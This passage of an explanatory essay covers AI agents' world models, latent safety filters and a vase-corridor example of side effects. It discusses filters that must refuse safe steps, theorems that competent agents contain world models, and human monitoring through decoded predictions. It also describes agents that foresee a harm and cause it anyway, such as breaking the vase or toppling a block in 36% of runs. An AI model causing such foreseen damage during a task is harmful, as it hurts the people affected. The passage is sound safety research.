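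Mootz and colleagues also show when a guarantee is possible. Let φ(z) be a safety score computed from the latent state, and let D(z) be the furthest that true safety can fall below its value at a reference state among the states that share z. If φ does not overstate safety at that reference state, then

h ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

If a discarded quantity decays over time, D stays finite, and the designer can build the margin into the filter. In the vase corridor, let h = 1 for an intact vase and h = −1 for a broken one, with the intact vase as the reference. An encoder that omits the vase then has D = 2, so a score of 1 guarantees only that h is at least −1, which is true even when the vase is broken.

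In the corridor, unlike in the theorem's example, it is sometimes possible to infer the damage from latent states that omit the vase. If every episode begins with an intact vase, a record of a straight step from square 3 is enough. The inference fails if some vases are already broken at the start, because the same latent states and actions then occur with both harmful and harmless steps.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much such confusion forces a filter to refuse safe steps. They group recorded steps that have similar latent states and actions, and calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe steps that fall in the same group as an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least this share of safe steps in order to refuse every unsafe step in the data.

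For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 recorded steps that did no damage were straight steps from square 3 past an already broken vase. If the latent state omits the vase's condition, those 200 steps look the same as the ones that broke a vase, and the overlap is 20%. If it records the condition, the overlap is zero.

The same paper compares three ways of using failure labels: training a classifier on top of an existing world model, adding a loss to the world model's training, and training a separate encoder that reads the observations directly. In a navigation task where a planner pushed a ball past a block, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With all three filters calibrated to the same limit on accepted unsafe actions, its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This is only one task, but the result suggests that even a world model trained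 on images may not separate safe from unsafe actions as well as a network trained for that purpose. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model's encoder dropped, but only if the observations contain it.

### Why competence at many goals requires a model of the vase

The experiments so far have not settled whether a capable agent would have to model side effects. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture.

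They consider an agent that receives a goal along with its history of observations and then chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve. The environment must have finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully, at least two actions and rules that never change. It must also be possible to reach every state from every other. Under these assumptions, an algorithm that can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

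√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that a straight step breaks the vase with probability 0.9 and that the agent can replace broken vases. The experimenter lets the agent either begin with action A and then break at most k vases in 50 straight steps, each past an intact vase, or begin with action B and then break more than k. A competent agent should choose the outcome it is more likely to achieve. For k = 20 it should begin with B, because it would almost certainly break more than 20 vases. As k increases, its choice switches to A at about 45, and dividing 45 by the 50 steps gives the breakage probability of 0.9. An agent that makes these choices well must contain that probability in some form.

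With δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the bound on the error for this probability is 0.064. For an accident with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows a competent agent to misjudge rare harms badly unless it can pursue very long goals.

The theorem does not cover the vase in the original corridor, because the agent can never return to a state with an intact vase after breaking it. Many of the side effects that people would most want an agent to foresee are also irreversible. The theorem does not cover these either, though an agent might still model them.

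A single reward imposes no comparable requirement. An agent trained only to reach the end of the corridor can take the straight step every time, whether that step always breaks the vase or never does. An agent that must succeed at both "reach square 5 with the vase intact" and "reach square 5 with the vase broken" has to know which step breaks the vase. A variety of goals helps only if some of them involve the vase, because an agent could achieve any number of position goals with a model that leaves the vase out.

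The goals also have to extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state, even if its behaviour contains no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

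*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and environments that they can only partly observe, provided that δ is below 1/2. It also shows that for agents that do not randomise, choices between two sequences of subgoals are enough. But the result for partly observed environments depends on goals that refer to the true state, which the agent may be unable to check. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the hidden facts. For example, an agent judged only by what its camera shows could achieve all its goals without modelling a vase behind the camera.

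### Representing a harm and weighing it

A sceptic could argue that an agent may predict a side effect and still cause it. Consider an agent with a perfect model of the vase, for which the careful step takes two moves instead of one. From square 3, the straight step leads to a value of 0.81 and the careful step to 0.729. The agent therefore takes the straight step and breaks the vase, even though it predicted exactly how the vase would break. Nothing in its loss discourages actions that it predicts will break the vase. If both steps took the same number of moves, the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

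The block task suggests that even a penalty may not be enough. Dreamer lost reward for toppling a red block, and ℓ could identify fallen blocks from its latent state, but its policy still toppled one in 36% of runs. The filter reduced this to 20% with the same frozen world model, so the improvement came from using the predictions differently. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the reward further might also have improved the policy.

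The theorem about general agents doesn't answer this objection. Richens and colleagues note that it proves the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. An agent that can follow instructions to reach the door with the vase either intact or broken must know how to do both. But if someone tells it only to reach the door, that knowledge gives it no reason to spare the vase.

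Those who think retained features could support foresight can reply that readout and influence are easier to add than missing information. A designer can add a penalty or a filter once the model predicts the harm, but neither can use information that the latent state lacks. Keon Woo Kim restates a standard result that supports this reply: if a latent state gives the exact probability of every hidden state, and the agent has correct models of transitions, observations and rewards, the latent state contains enough information to calculate the optimal values for any reward defined on those hidden states. If a designer then added a penalty for broken vases, the agent would need a new policy but could keep the same encoder.

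Sceptics can answer that real agents fall well short of this ideal. Kim also notes that learning to predict recorded events does not establish what would happen under other actions without further assumptions or interventions. The frozen world models of Pong lost track of the ball when a different policy took control, so a policy trained to spare the vase could also lead the model into situations it predicts badly. The designer also has to think of the vase before adding the penalty.

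The two cases therefore differ more on MuZero than on Dreamer, whose reconstruction loss favours storing a visible vase. MuZero's latent states may contain no information about the vase for a filter to use unless the designers add the penalty during training, which would make the vase relevant to reward.

### Foresight by a person reading the latent state

A person can use a prediction even if it has no influence on the agent. If the world model stores the vase and predicts its condition correctly, someone with a decoder can see the broken vase in the predicted image and stop the agent. This can work even if the agent is indifferent to vases, because the person judges that a broken vase is bad.

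The person first has to obtain the relevant prediction. Dreamer does not search when it acts, and MuZero's search may never try the careful step, so the person may need to unroll both steps separately to find out whether a harmless alternative exists. They would also need to check the decoder against real outcomes.

Another option is the algorithm from Richens and colleagues, which recovers predictions from an agent's choices without access to its latent state. They suggest that models recovered this way could help people check the safety of plans, especially for agents that pursue long-term goals. But even their small test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and they leave scalable methods to future work. The algorithm also requires an agent that accepts goals as instructions, which the standard versions of AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer do not.

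The filter for the Skittles task checked 15 actions per second, far too many for a person to review as decoded images. Its designers had to label spills in the training data in advance, so they could prevent only the kinds of harm they had thought to label.
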